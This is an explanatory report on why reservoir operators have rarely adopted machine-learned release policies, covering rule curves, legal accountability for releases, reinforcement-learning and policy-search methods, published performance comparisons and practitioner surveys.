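# Why water managers have been slow to adopt machine-learned reservoir policies, and what part opacity plays

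## How a reservoir is operated and who answers for a release

Operating a reservoir means deciding how much water to let out of a dam, and when. Typically a person makes that decision every day or every week with the help of a written rule. For more than two decades researchers have trained computers to make it instead, but practitioners (the operators, their managers and the consultants they hire) have rarely used the results. To understand why, it helps to know what the written rules look like, how far an operator may stray from them, and who complains after a bad release.

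### The water balance

An operator's bookkeeping comes down to one line:

next storage = storage + inflow − release − losses

Storage is the water in the lake today. Inflow is what rivers and rain will add over the coming day or week, and losses are mostly evaporation and seepage. The operator controls only the release, and the other terms are less certain than they look in the equation. Next week's inflow is always partly a guess, and *Models and Realities of Reservoir Operation*, a 2009 editorial in the *Journal of Water Resources Planning and Management*, lists seepage, inaccurate flow ratings for outlets and rivers, and unrecorded diversions among the sources of error in the calculation.

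A reservoir serves several purposes that conflict. Flood control requires empty space, but irrigation districts and cities want water kept for the summer, power companies want to run it through turbines when electricity prices are high, and fish need some of it in the river at particular times of year. Engineers in other fields deal with uncertainty by adding a margin of safety. For reservoirs, as the editorial points out, it is difficult even to define which way the margin should go, because holding less water reduces the risk from floods but increases the risk from drought.

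The usual compromise is to divide the lake into layers. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress. Its report *Army Corps of Engineers* (2016) describes the layers at dams owned by the Corps, which has more than 700. The inactive pool at the bottom collects sediment. The conservation pool above it holds water for supply, hydropower, recreation and wildlife. The flood pool at the top is meant to hold storm runoff.

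### Rule curves and water control manuals

A rule curve is a line showing a reservoir's target or maximum storage for each day of the year. In a reservoir used for both water storage and flood control, it marks the boundary between the conservation pool and the flood pool, which can move with the seasons. Belin (2018) describes the common shapes in *Adapting to Change*. In many flood-control reservoirs, the curve is low through the wet months and rises as the rain decreases, so that the lake can fill for summer. Where flood risk is small, the curve may be nearly flat.

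Take an invented reservoir with a capacity of 100 units. Today's point on the rule curve, the ceiling, is 60. The lake holds 55 units, the operator expects 20 more to flow in this week, and water users need 10. The rule is to release whichever is larger, the demand or the excess over the ceiling:

release = max(demand, storage + expected inflow − ceiling) = max(10, 55 + 20 − 60) = 15

Leaving losses aside, the reservoir ends the week at 60, with 40 units of empty space for a storm. Nobody had ordered five of the 15 units released. If the rain misses and only 5 units flow in, storage drops to 45, and farmers may need those five units in August. If 70 flow in, storage would reach 110, above the lake's capacity of 100, so the operator has to open the gates much further during the week or let water go over the spillway. In either case, the operator can show anyone who asks how the 15-unit release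 was calculated.

In the United States, the rule curve is part of a water control manual, the official document on how to operate a dam, especially in floods. GAO counted 841 dams under such manuals, including 707 owned by the Corps and 134 owned or operated by others, where the Corps is responsible for flood operations. eCFR's *Flood Control Regulations* sets out those other owners' federal obligations. The Corps draws up a diagram or table of releases, which its representative, the dam's owner and the operating agency all sign. The owners must keep the flood space available. When a storm fills it, they must empty it as fast as they safely can without pushing the river downstream above set limits, and they may not change releases dangerously fast. The agencies must also hold a public meeting about the plan and publish notices in local newspapers for three consecutive weeks, and anyone may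 ask to read the manual.

Some of these instructions leave very little to judgement. *In re Downstream Addicks and Barker (Texas) Flood-Control Reservoirs* (Smith, 2026), a US Court of Federal Claims ruling, quotes the 2012 manual for two flood-control dams west of Houston. In an ordinary flood, the staff keep the gates shut to protect the city. If the water reaches 101 feet above sea level behind Addicks, or 95.7 feet behind Barker, and is still rising, they release it at the rate printed schedules give for the pool's height and speed of rise.

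The manuals are often old. The Corps based them on rainfall and river records from the decades before each dam's construction, and Belin notes that two-thirds of the dams it manages are more than fifty years old. Corps regulations call for a review at least every ten years. Officials in all 15 districts that GAO interviewed said they reviewed manuals informally and kept no record of it. In one district nobody still on the staff had worked on the manual for a certain project, and the officials did not know why their predecessors had written it the way they did. So a rule can be perfectly easy to follow and still leave its users unable to explain the thinking behind it. (GAO later recorded that the Corps updated its guidance on reviews in November 2018.)

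The cost of revising a manual varies widely. One district told GAO that it had revised one section of a plan for about $100,000. Another had spent over $10 million and more than 25 years on a manual covering several projects, mainly because of lawsuits over the revisions.

### How much discretion an operator keeps

Operators have more freedom than the word "rule" suggests, particularly below the ceiling. According to the 2009 editorial, operators, unlike models, allow for imperfect information by tempering releases with forecasts, intuition and hedging. Hedging means delivering a little less than people want now to avoid a severe shortage later. With 30 units in the invented reservoir and a dry summer ahead, an operator might release 8 units when demand is 10.

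Dam operators normally need permission to depart from the written plan. The Corps calls a temporary departure a deviation. At the Corps' own dams, the district first analyses the risk, and the commander of the regional division normally has to approve the deviation. Belin distinguishes emergency deviations, planned ones, and unplanned ones that are not emergencies. In December 2014, during the California drought, the Corps approved a deviation that let one reservoir temporarily keep the water from a rainstorm. The owner of a dam outside the Corps may depart from the flood plan without advance approval only in an emergency, to protect the dam or avoid another serious hazard. The owner must then report the action immediately and send the Corps a written justification the same day.

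Permanent changes are harder still. According to Belin, Congress must approve any change that reallocates 50,000 acre-feet of storage or 15 percent of the total. (An acre-foot is enough water to cover an acre one foot deep.) Raising the ceiling of the invented reservoir from 60 to 75 all year round would reach the 15 percent threshold. The Corps can make smaller changes on its own authority, but Belin finds that it generally does so only when the main stakeholders support the change, or at least do not object, and pay for most of the work.

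### Who can demand an explanation

An operator may have to justify a release to their manager, the regulator or the dam's owner, the water users, and the people living downstream.

A manager can prevent a release by refusing a deviation or overruling the operator. Under the federal flood rules, if a dam's owner refuses to follow the Corps's instructions, the Corps sends a letter that gives the reasons for them and notifies the owner of the violation. It can then take steps to force compliance. In an emergency, the Corps may take over the daily flood decisions without waiting for the owner to ask.

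Water users can complain, lobby and sue, and occasionally they get a release changed the same day. On 30 January 2025, irrigation managers in California's Central Valley heard that the Corps planned to raise the flow from two dams to the full capacity of the river channels within two hours. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Acting on Trump’s order, federal officials opened up two California dams* (2025), they persuaded the Corps to release less and to wait until the next day. The flow from one of the dams, Terminus, still rose from 57 to more than 1,500 cubic feet per second. One Corps spokesman said the releases were within the channels' capacity, and another said they would provide water for fighting wildfires. Farmers had been counting on that water for summer irrigation.

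Schiff (2025), a senator for California, objected in a letter to the Pentagon that the channels do not connect to Southern California, where the fires were. He asked whether the Corps had analysed the impact beforehand, consulted other federal agencies or considered irrigation supplies, and whether it was concerned about flooding or the state of the levees. He also requested a briefing on the full rationale. Much of the dispute was about purpose, and keeping the release within the limits of the channel did not settle it because the people who had lost the water could not see what the release was for.

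People downstream mostly challenge releases afterwards, in court. During Hurricane Harvey in August 2017, the Army Corps of Engineers followed the Addicks and Barker manual, as both sides later agreed. Releases under the emergency schedules peaked at a combined 13,800 cubic feet per second, compared with the Corps's normal limit of 2,000. Flooded owners sued, and in April 2026 Judge Smith held that the government had taken their property and owed them compensation. He compared the flooding with what would have happened if the gates had stayed shut. He also rejected the government's necessity defence, because the Corps had opened the gates before the dams were in imminent danger.

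Upstream owners had already won their case over the Corps' decision to store water to protect downtown Houston, which flooded private land behind the dams. In *Ablan v. US* (2025), the Federal Circuit upheld the government's liability for that flooding too. In July 2026 Sauer (2026), the Solicitor General, asked for more time to decide whether to take the case to the Supreme Court. Under the current rulings, the government is liable for both storing and releasing water at the same two dams during the same storm.

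Neither result required proof that anyone had been careless. The US Constitution requires the government to pay when it takes private property for public use, even if it has good reasons. A new way of operating can lead to such claims. Jensen's *Federal Circuit Affirms Missouri River Restoration is Per Se Taking of Farmland* describes a case in which the Corps' work to restore the Missouri River's natural condition caused recurring floods on farms, and the court ordered compensation on the same principle.

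An operator's reasons for a release matter more when the claim is negligence. After the 2011 floods in Brisbane, Australia, thousands of residents joined a class action over releases from Wivenhoe Dam. According to GreenCareer's *Court rejects dam appeal*, the trial judge held the operator, Seqwater, liable for engineers who had not followed a manual they had helped to develop. *NSW Supreme Court overturns initial Brisbane Flood class action decision* (2021) puts the compensation at stake at about 800 million Australian dollars. The trial judgment in *Rodriguez & Sons v Queensland Bulk Water Supply Auth* (2019) considered one defence open to professionals, which is that a significant number of respected peers widely accept what they did as competent practice.

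Seqwater won on appeal in September 2021. Crown Law's *Application of s 36 of the Civil Liability Act 2003 (Qld)* explains that a public authority is liable only if its conduct was so unreasonable that no authority with the same functions could properly consider it reasonable. The court took into account that the engineers had followed the senior flood engineer's strategy. According to HRCareer's *Dam crew wins flood appeal*, the judges added that departing from the manual would not in itself have been a breach. The flood victims then lost in Australia's High Court. Seqwater was cleared despite its alleged departure from the manual, whereas following a manual had not protected the Corps in Houston. But Seqwater took ten years to clear itself, and part of its defence was that its engineers had been working to a common plan.

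### Learned policies and the puzzle of their uptake

A release policy is any rule or function that uses what is known today (storage, date, inflow, forecasts) to determine how much water to release. The one-line rule for the invented reservoir is one example, and on any given day it has a single adjustable number, the ceiling. A learned policy is a release policy with adjustable numbers, possibly hundreds, that a computer has fitted by trial in simulation or from data.

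Because a reservoir has several jobs, the search for a good policy usually produces a Pareto set instead of a single best policy. No policy in this set can be improved on one objective without doing worse on another. For the invented reservoir, the set could include both a ceiling of 60, which is safer in floods, and a ceiling of 70, which is better in droughts, and a person would have to choose between them.

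A policy is opaque, or a black box, when its users cannot tell from its form why it recommends a given release. A neural network is a long chain of weighted sums, and even with every weight printed out, users cannot trace a release to its reason as they can trace the 15 units back to the ceiling.

Researchers have little doubt that computation can help. *Inferring efficient operating rules in multireservoir water resource systems* (Macian-Sorribes and Pulido-Velazquez, 2019) reviews several families of methods for deriving efficient rules, and *Optimization methods in water system operation* (Becker, Jagtenberg and colleagues, 2024) states that mathematical optimisation can improve decisions in water management. Practitioners have reasons for caution unrelated to opacity. According to the 2009 editorial, the models that planners used to test new operating rules for the river basin shared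 by Georgia, Alabama and Florida failed to predict the fall in storage to record lows in 2006 and 2007. A manager might well remember that failure when offered a policy with excellent simulated results.

In simulation, machine-learned policies often outperform current operating rules, yet surveys find few of them in use at real dams. Researchers often blame opacity for the slow adoption, though they have seldom measured its effect.

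## How learned release policies are trained and how well they perform

A learned policy begins as a function filled with arbitrary numbers, so its first releases make no sense. A computer runs the policy through a simulated reservoir, often millions of times, and adjusts the numbers to improve a score. Engineers design the score to reward the reservoir's purposes, such as generating electricity or avoiding shortages. The simulator combines the water balance, the limits of the outlets and a series of inflows, which may come from records or from a random generator that imitates them. Training is done in simulation because a half-trained policy controlling real gates could cause a flood.

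*Fill-and-Spill* (Sadeghi Tabas and Samadi, 2024) traces reinforcement learning in the water field to a 1996 proposal for controlling hydraulic networks, and cites a group of reservoirs in Scotland as an early case from 1998. The main methods today are value-based learning, direct policy search and policy gradients.

### Value-based learning

Value-based learning assigns a number to every release that an operator could make in every situation, then picks the release with the highest number. The number has to cover the future as well as the present, since water that leaves today is not there in August. The Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman, defines it:

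Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × E[ max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) ]

Here s is the state of the reservoir (storage, date and perhaps inflow), a is the release, and r is the immediate reward, such as the electricity generated this week. The release and the inflow lead to a new state, s′. The last term is the value of the best release in that state, averaged (E) over the possible inflows. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count.

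*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Hydropower Reservoir Operation* (Xu, Meng and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the trade-off between generating energy now and saving water for later at Huanren, a hydropower reservoir in north-eastern China. When the water is at 292 metres, the highest turbine output generates 5.5 units of energy over the next ten days but lowers the lake by a metre, which leaves an expected future value of 5.6. A more modest output generates 5.0 units and keeps the lake at 292 metres, with an expected future value of 6.3. The modest output is better overall, with a total of 11.3 compared with 11.1.

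Stochastic dynamic programming, the classical method, solves the equation on a grid in which each cell pairs a storage level with an inflow class. Its inputs are the storage levels, the inflow classes, the probabilities of moving between classes from one period to the next, and the reward. The computer starts with the last period of the year and works backwards, finding the best release for each cell from the values already computed for the following period. It repeats this calculation over the year until the results settle. The output is a table with a release for every cell.

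The table grows very fast. Xu and colleagues divide Huanren's water level into ten intervals, its inflow into six and the year into 36 periods. That makes 2,160 states and, with six possible turbine outputs for each, 12,960 values in the table. Adding a second reservoir of the same kind would raise the total to about 4.7 million. Engineers call this the curse of dimensionality, and it is a major reason they turned to learning.

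Fitted Q-iteration replaces the table with a function fitted to examples. According to Sadeghi Tabas and Samadi, Castelletti and colleagues applied it in 2010 to the daily operation of a single reservoir in Italy, using decision trees as the function. The input is a collection of recorded or simulated steps, each with a state, a release, a reward and the state that followed. The computer first sets every Q to zero. It then calculates a target for each example, which is the reward plus the discounted value of the best release in the next state, and fits trees to predict the targets from the state and the release. After one round the trees predict a single day's reward, and after ten rounds their predictions cover ten days. The computer repeats the process until the predictions barely change. The method doesn't need inflow probabilities as an input because the examples already reflect them.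 The fitted function is hard to read when it averages dozens of trees, although a single small tree is easy to follow.

A deep Q-network uses a neural network in place of the trees and gathers its examples during training. In Xu and colleagues' version, the network takes in the period, the water level and the expected inflow, and produces a value for each of six turbine outputs. About nine times in ten, the program chooses the output with the highest value. Otherwise it picks one at random, in case another is better. It stores each step in a memory and trains on random batches, because consecutive ten-day periods are too similar for the network to learn much from them. A second copy of the network, which the program updates only occasionally, provides the future values in the Bellman equation. Without this copy, every adjustment to the network would also change the training targets, and training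 might never converge.

At Huanren, when the network had no information on inflow, or treated the next period's inflow as certain, the policy ran the turbines so hard that the lake spent most of the time at its minimum level. The version that averaged over possible inflows kept the lake much closer to the ideal levels.

### Direct policy search

Direct policy search does without the values. An engineer chooses the form of the release function, and the computer looks for the numbers that make it perform best. A common form is a sum of radial basis functions:

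u = Σᵢ wᵢ exp( −Σⱼ (xⱼ − cᵢⱼ)² / bᵢⱼ² )

The release is u and the inputs are x. Each term i is a smooth bump that peaks where the inputs match its centre c and fades with distance at a rate set by its widths b. The weight w sets how much the bump adds to or subtracts from the release.

Take the invented reservoir again, with 55 units in storage, 20 expected and a rule curve that gave a release of 15. Suppose a trained policy has four bumps and three inputs, all scaled to run from 0 to 1: a storage of 0.55, an inflow of 0.20 and a date of 0.10, which is early February. The first bump has its centre at 0.75, 0.40 and 0.30, and its widths are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. The sum in the exponent is 0.25 + 0.16 + 0.11 = 0.52, so the bump's height is about 0.6. If the other heights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the weights are 20, 18, −10 and 30, then:

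release = 20 × 0.6 + 18 × 0.5 − 10 × 0.3 + 30 × 0.2 = 24

The policy releases 24 units and leaves the lake at 51, nine below the ceiling. That may be wise if a second storm often followed in past Februaries, or it may reflect a chance pattern in the training record. An operator cannot tell which by repeating the arithmetic.

Water researchers mostly use evolutionary algorithms to find the numbers. The computer draws many random sets of numbers and runs each one through the whole inflow record, keeping a separate score for each objective. It discards any set that another set beats, creates new ones by mixing and slightly altering the survivors, and repeats the process. The sets that remain at the end form a Pareto set, so nobody has to decide beforehand how to weigh days of flooding against a water shortage.

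In *Reinforcement Learning of Multi-Timescale Forecast Information for Designing Operating Policies* (2025), Zanutto, Ficchì and colleagues searched for release policies for Lake Como in northern Italy. A high lake floods the city of Como, and a low one harms shipping and tourism and leaves farms downstream short of water. They sought to minimize the number of days above a flood level, the water shortage, and the number of days below a minimum level. Each search tested two million candidate policies on 20 years of daily data, which amounts to 40 million simulated years. The search also determined which forecasts the policy would use and how many days ahead those forecasts would extend.

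### Policy-gradient methods

Policy-gradient methods also adjust the release function directly, but they calculate which way to move each parameter instead of mixing candidates at random, which makes very large networks practical. Most versions in use at reservoirs are actor-critic methods, in which one network, the actor, turns the state into a release and a second, the critic, estimates Q. Unlike a deep Q-network, which chooses from a list of releases, the actor can output any release within the limits.

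Sadeghi Tabas and Samadi trained four such methods for Folsom Reservoir in California. The inputs are the storage and two numbers that place the month on a circle, so that December is next to January. At each monthly step, the actor produces a release, and the program may add random noise to it. The simulator applies the water balance and returns a reward equal to the electricity generated, minus the square of any shortage, minus a heavy penalty for spills that exceed the downstream channel's capacity.

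The program stores the step and draws a random batch of 64 steps from its memory. It first adjusts the critic so that its estimates fit the Bellman equation better. It then calculates how the critic's estimate would change if the release were slightly larger or smaller, and adjusts every number in the actor to raise that estimate. Training ran through 65 years of monthly data 30,000 times and took about 25 hours on a high-performance computer.

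Soft actor-critic, one of the methods in the Folsom study, adds a bonus for randomness to the reward so that the program keeps trying different releases and does not settle too early on a mediocre policy. Campo Carrera and Udias (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for complex hydropower management*, chose soft actor-critic for a hydropower plant in Ecuador after another popular method performed unsatisfactorily.

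### How many numbers a policy contains

The policy that released 24 units contains 28 numbers: 12 centres, 12 widths and 4 weights. The Lake Como policies have 36 without forecasts, 55 with one forecast and 78 with two. Neural networks have far more, because every node has a weight for each node in the previous layer, plus a constant. A small network with three inputs, two hidden layers of 64 nodes and ten possible releases has 4 × 64 + 65 × 64 + 65 × 10 = 5,066 numbers. By the same arithmetic, the Huanren network has about 21,000, and the most profitable policy in Ecuador has about three million.

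None of these numbers has a physical meaning, whereas the ceiling of 60 marks where the flood space begins. Nothing in particular happens at 75 units of storage, for example, even though a bump is centred at 0.75. The bumps overlap, and moving one changes releases over a wide range of conditions. So even the 28-number policy is opaque. Some researchers have responded with policies short enough to read, and others with sensitivity analysis, which measures after training how much each input affects the releases.

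### Results against recorded operation

In Ecuador, Campo Carrera and Udias compared learned policies with operators' recorded decisions at Baba, a small hydropower reservoir that also sends water to a much larger one. They trained the policies to run Baba hour by hour, using synthetic inflows for 1950 to 2015, then tested them by replaying the inflows of 2015 to 2024. Actual operation earned $153.7 million in that decade, counting the estimated value of the water sent on. The seven learned policies would have earned between 2.13 and 9.43 percent more, averaging 7 percent, and the best would have added about $1.45 million a year. All seven also reduced the peak flow over the uncontrolled spillway, by 7 to 9 percent.

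Every policy started the turbines more often than the operators had, between 0.44 and 1.09 times a day compared with 0.36. Frequent starts wear the turbines. The training score penalized starts, but the reported gain does not account for maintenance costs.

The test was also less independent than the dates suggest, because the researchers fitted part of the simulator to records from 2015 to 2024, the test decade. That part is a neural network that predicts how water levels, flows and power respond to a decision. When they fed it the operators' actual decisions, the total earnings came out within 0.89 percent of the real figure. A gain of 2.13 percent is therefore not far outside the simulator's error, while 9.43 percent is well outside it. But 9.43 percent is the best of seven results on the test decade, and a manager choosing among the policies in 2015 could not have known which would perform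 best.

The Folsom results were mixed. The learned policies delivered 91 percent of the water demanded, against 90 percent in recorded operation. The best of them generated 2.5 percent more electricity than the historical average and the worst 1.1 percent less. The shortage in the worst year ranged from 62 to 76 percent of annual demand, against 70 percent in recorded operation. The learned policies recovered from shortages more readily. A simple rule, releasing whatever users want while there is water, delivered 97 percent but was the slowest to recover. Sadeghi Tabas and Samadi scored the policies on the years 1955 to 2020, which had also supplied the training data, along with a synthetic century based on them.

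### Results against other computed policies

Other studies compare a learned policy with another computed policy. Over the inflows of 1980 to 2010, the deep Q-network at Huanren generated about 3 percent more electricity than stochastic dynamic programming, and about 2 percent less than a calculation with perfect knowledge of the future. It kept output above the guaranteed minimum 92.5 percent of the time, against 86.5 percent for stochastic dynamic programming. Both methods received the observed inflow for the next ten days as if it were a forecast, so the comparison is fair, but it doesn't show how either would perform with a real ten-day forecast. The 400 years of synthetic inflows used in training came from a statistical model of the same 1980 to 2010 record, so the test was not independent of the training data.

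Researchers often grade a Pareto set of policies by its hypervolume, the size of the region of outcomes that at least one policy in the set equals or beats, measured from a fixed worst-case point. Suppose flood safety and water supply each run from 0 to 1. One policy scores 0.9 and 0.4, and another scores 0.5 and 0.8. Together they cover 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.56 of the square. A 10 percent larger hypervolume does not mean 10 percent fewer floods.

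At Lake Como, the new policies achieved 18 percent more hypervolume than policies that used only the date and the lake level, and 6 percent more than a two-step method that selects the forecasts first. The search consistently selected a local three-day forecast, which the lake's operator already consults. The 18 percent is therefore the gain from giving forecasts to a policy that had none, and the gain over the operator could be much smaller. Zanutto and colleagues also optimised and scored the policies on the same years, 1999 to 2018, using synthetic local forecasts for the years before 2014, when the real ones begin.

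In *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Water Management*, Osika, Rădulescu and colleagues (2025) tested whether general-purpose reinforcement learning could match evolutionary direct policy search, which water researchers had developed for reservoirs. They built a model of the Nile in which a policy sets the monthly releases of four dams for 20 years. The four objectives concern irrigation shortages in Egypt and in Sudan, the water level behind Egypt's High Aswan Dam, and hydropower in Ethiopia. Their follow-up, *MORL4Water* (2026), gave every method 48 hours of training and added the Susquehanna River in the eastern United States, with six objectives. The table gives the hypervolume of three general-purpose methods as a share of what direct policy search achieved.

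| General method | Nile, 2025 | Nile, 2026 | Susquehanna, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPI-LS | 68% | 90% | 18% |
| PCN | 10% | 28% | 0.2% |
| CapQL | 1% | 20% | 3% |

In the 2026 test, GPI-LS nearly matched direct policy search on the Nile with an average of 28 policies instead of 845, which would make it easier for a person to choose among them. The Susquehanna scores look very poor because hypervolume multiplies shortfalls across objectives, so a policy that falls 25 percent short on each of six objectives covers only about 18 percent of the volume. On another measure, the average benefit to users who weigh the objectives differently, CapQL came within 3 percent of direct policy search on the Susquehanna. Still, no general method beat the specialised one on either river by either measure. A manager who is offered a very large network can reasonably ask whether a policy defined by a few dozen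 numbers would do as well.

### What the simulators leave out

Practitioners often complain that simulated reservoirs are easier to run than real ones. Some are little more than tests for algorithms. In *Model-Driven Policy Optimization in Differentiable Simulators via Stochastic Exploration* (2026), the rainfall at each step is the absolute value of a random draw from a fixed bell curve, so there is no wet or dry season, and the only aim is to keep water levels within a range. *Boundary-aware Reinforcement Learning for Hypercube State Spaces via Deterministic Policy Gradient* (2026) reports slightly better performance on a chain of five reservoirs, but the model reduces each one to its distance from a target level. Gains on problems like these are evidence about the algorithms but are of little use to a dam's manager.

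Even the more detailed simulators tend to assume that gates release exactly the amount ordered and that turbines are available whenever the policy requires them. In the Huanren simulation, turbines convert 90 percent of the water's energy at any water level or flow.

Simulators often treat demand as known, too. Sadeghi Tabas and Samadi based demand at Folsom on the average releases for each time of year from 1995 to 2016. They point out that real demand changes with the climate and the economy, and that Folsom runs in coordination with other federal reservoirs. They also left out several smaller reservoirs upstream that provide extra flood space in large storms.

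The models reduce the law to a few limits, such as a minimum flow, a maximum safe release and a simplified rule curve. They leave out the commanders who must approve deviations from the operating rules and the irrigation districts that may object. In the Nile model, a single policy controls dams in Ethiopia, Sudan and Egypt, whose governments have failed to agree on how to share the river.

These omissions distort comparisons with historical operations the most, because the operators worked under conditions that the simulated policy never faced. If one of Baba's two turbines had been out for repairs for a month, the recorded earnings would include the loss, and a simulated policy with both turbines running would earn more even if it made the same decisions. At Folsom, the operators were serving a wider system rather than the demand curve in the simulator. Some of the shortages counted against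 them may have occurred because they deliberately kept water for another purpose.

A fairer test would run the current rule and the learned policy through the same simulator, using the forecasts available at the time and inflows from years not used to build either the policy or the simulator. None of these studies did all of this. The true gain could well be smaller than the published one and still be worth having. At Baba, even the weakest policy's 2.13 percent gain is worth more than $300,000 a year. But a smaller gain gives a manager less reason to risk a release that nobody on the staff can explain.

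## What surveys and operating practice show about uptake

Nearly all the evidence on uptake concerns optimisation in general, of which learned policies are only one kind. In optimisation, a computer searches for the best releases or the best operating rule. It can do this by training a neural network, or by adjusting the points of a rule curve to minimise simulated shortages, which produces a curve as easy to read as any other. The usual alternative is simulation, in which a person proposes a rule and the computer works out what would happen under it.

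### Ten water companies in England and Wales

Pianosi, Dobson and Wagener (2020), in *Use of Reservoir Operation Optimization Methods in Practice*, surveyed water resource managers in England and Wales, where they thought optimisation had a good chance of being useful. Water companies there are private, so they should want to run their reservoirs efficiently. Every five years, each company must write a drought plan and a plan for meeting demand over the next 25 years, and get approval from the regulator, the Environment Agency. About 80 percent of the population gets its water from treatment works that can draw on several sources, so the companies have some choice about which reservoir to use and when.

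The researchers held pilot interviews at two companies, then sent an online questionnaire to 11 others that run more than one large reservoir. Eight replied. These ten companies hold 88 percent of the water-supply storage in England and Wales. The three that did not reply hold about 8 percent, so their answers would probably not have changed the results much. The researchers also interviewed nine consultants, three in Britain and six in Australia, South Africa and South Korea.

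They had planned to ask which optimisation algorithms the companies used, but they found in the pilot interviews that managers knew little about the different algorithms or were unsure what optimisation was for. They dropped the question and worded others hypothetically so that people who had never used optimisation could answer them.

All ten companies have rule curves, but most use them informally. Staff rely heavily on expert judgement, both in normal times and in droughts, and often involve more colleagues in decisions when water is short. Most respondents know simulation software and use it to compare possible decisions.

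Only two companies reported using optimisation software in real time, and Pianosi and colleagues suspect that even these two meant something different by optimisation than researchers do. Researchers who write about reservoir optimisation are mostly concerned with when to use water, but almost all the respondents thought of it as choosing between sources. Suppose a city needs 10 units of water this week. Taking six from the invented reservoir and four from a neighbouring one is a choice between sources, while releasing eight now and saving two for August is a choice about timing. The respondents may think in terms of sources because the simulation software common in Britain, such as Aquator and Miser, matches sources to demands.

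The questionnaire responses showed no single main reason why companies make so little use of optimisation. About half of the respondents said they were evaluating it or had started to use it, and most expected it to become much more common. They most valued the ability to interact with the software and to manipulate and display its results.

The consultants confirmed that optimisation is rare. One of them had used a genetic algorithm (a kind of evolutionary search) to find good rule curves, much as researchers do, but the purpose was to imitate how a water company would behave in droughts worse than any on record. The client received an assessment of its vulnerability to drought but not the optimised curves.

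Ten companies are too few for statistics, though they hold most of the storage in question. A more serious weakness is that large companies often separate planning from operations, so the people who answered may not have known what software the operators use. Some of the consultants were already working with the researchers. The discussion of causes draws partly on the researchers' own experience with the industry, and the journal published *Use of Reservoir Operation Optimization Methods in Practice* as a forum paper, its category for fact-based opinion pieces. Because the researchers dropped the question about algorithms, the answers cannot show how many managers had considered a learned policy or even heard of one.

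### Evidence from other places and decades

Other studies over some forty years had similar findings, mostly in less detail. Helweg, Hinks and Ford (1982), in *Reservoir Systems Optimization*, reported that no major reservoir system used optimisation models for real-time operation. Their representative cases were two large American systems, the Central Valley Project in California and the dams of the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal agency. The TVA was developing optimisation models but had not yet used them. The reasons given were a lack of support from senior management, too few qualified staff, inflexible models and inadequate computers. Helweg and his co-authors still thought the potential benefits were large.

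Four years later Rogers and Fiering surveyed practitioners in the United States. Pianosi and colleagues, who believe this was the first survey of its kind, report that it showed very limited use of systems analysis, the wider field to which reservoir optimisation belongs. The next survey they mention is from 2017, when Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed practitioners in the United States and Asia. All the interviewees used simulation, but most had "never implemented formal optimization algorithms" and preferred to make up scenarios by hand or use a simple search.

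Interviews published in 2016 show that water managers, operators and planners in southern Alberta, Canada, cooperate across the whole river basin, base releases on the current state of the system and announce any rationing early in the season. They have no rules for hedging against later shortages, which an optimised policy would probably include. But a policy that revised allocations every week might suit them badly even if it performed better in simulation, because farmers can plan their planting if they know in spring how much water they will get.

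Ilich and Todorović wrote in *Practical applicability of mathematical optimization for reservoir operation and river basin management* (2024) that most operators still go by "gut feelings", or at best by simple rules drawn from experience or spreadsheets. Their paper is a literature review, so it is weaker evidence than a new survey would be, but it suggests that two specialists saw little change in the years after the British survey.

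Not everyone agrees that uptake is low. *Uncertainty Representation in Stochastic Reservoir Optimization* (Lamontagne, Stedinger and colleagues, 2014) describes optimisation models as "widely used" to advise the managers of reservoirs and hydropower systems, though its summary gives no figures. The disagreement may be smaller than it looks. The description covers hydropower, where other researchers also accept that optimisation is common, and advising a manager can mean anything from a planning study every ten years to a recommended release every morning.

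### The reasons practitioners and researchers give

The best-known list of causes is in Labadie (2004), *Optimal Operation of Multireservoir Systems*, a review of the field. Labadie suggested seven possible reasons for the gap between research and practice:

- Operators distrust models that seem meant to replace their judgement, and are more comfortable with simulation.
- Weak computers used to force simplifications that operators would not accept.
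- Optimisation models are mathematically more complex than simulation models and so harder to understand.
- Many of them deal poorly with risk and uncertainty.
- There are so many methods that it is hard to know which to choose.
- Some methods need custom programming.
- Many produce the best releases for a past series of inflows instead of a rule for the future.

He presented these reasons as possibilities and offered no survey data to rank them. Practitioners' remarks, most from the British survey, support some better than others.

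**Unrealistic models** were the respondents' main reservation about the simulation software they already had. Operators know and worry about the detailed regulations and recurring equipment faults that research models leave out. One consultant called optimised results "inherently optimistic due to the assumption that the system is working perfectly", and said they lead to overly risky decisions. In the invented reservoir, an optimiser might keep the lake at its ceiling until the day before a storm because the simulated gates always open. An operator who knows one gate sticks would start lowering the lake much earlier.

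*The importance of realism in reservoir operation optimisation* (Dobson, 2017) attributes slow uptake to researchers' focus on sophisticated techniques at the expense of realism. Dobson was also one of the three researchers behind the British survey, so this finding is not independent of it. The 2009 editorial *Models and Realities of Reservoir Operation* gives examples of the consequences when a model's predicted gains do not appear. At best, water managers miss a chance to agree on a policy, and at worst, a city's water supply is at risk.

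Pianosi and colleagues accept only part of this complaint. They argue that a more detailed model is not always more accurate, that a few inputs usually determine the summary figures managers use to make decisions, and that a method that allows for forecast errors can make up for much of the forecasts' inaccuracy. They would like researchers to test how useful a model is for decisions instead of assuming that more detail makes it better. That is sensible, but such a test will not reassure operators who deal with sticking gates unless it includes that problem.

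Simulation lets staff combine the computer's answer with what they know about the system, whereas an optimiser gives them one best answer and leaves little room for adjustment. One consultant thought the human side of the system so complex that "anything as formal as optimisation is unlikely to be of benefit". Another complained that water companies either follow the consultants' rule curves rigidly or ignore them, instead of weighing them alongside other knowledge as the consultants would like. Rule curves are about as readable as a policy can be, so opacity is unlikely to be the reason these clients ignore them.

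Weak computers have become a much less important obstacle than they were in the 1982 list. By 2004 Labadie thought that desktop machines had removed much of the need for crude approximations. The shortage of skilled staff, also on the list, has lasted longer. Several comments from the British respondents and consultants concerned the training and expertise that new methods require. Pianosi and colleagues fault researchers for judging a method only by how much it improves operations, and propose dividing the improvement by the cost and difficulty of putting the method into practice.

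A British respondent said optimisation would be applicable "if regulators approve of the methods and lots of other water companies use them". If every company feels this way, none will want to go first. A consultant added that changing established practices attracts a lot of scrutiny from regulators. Giuliani, Herman and colleagues (2014), in *Many-objective reservoir policy identification and refinement to reduce policy inertia and myopia*, blame inflexible water law for a similar inertia in the United States, where institutions rarely change their practices except after a dramatic failure or a conflict over water.

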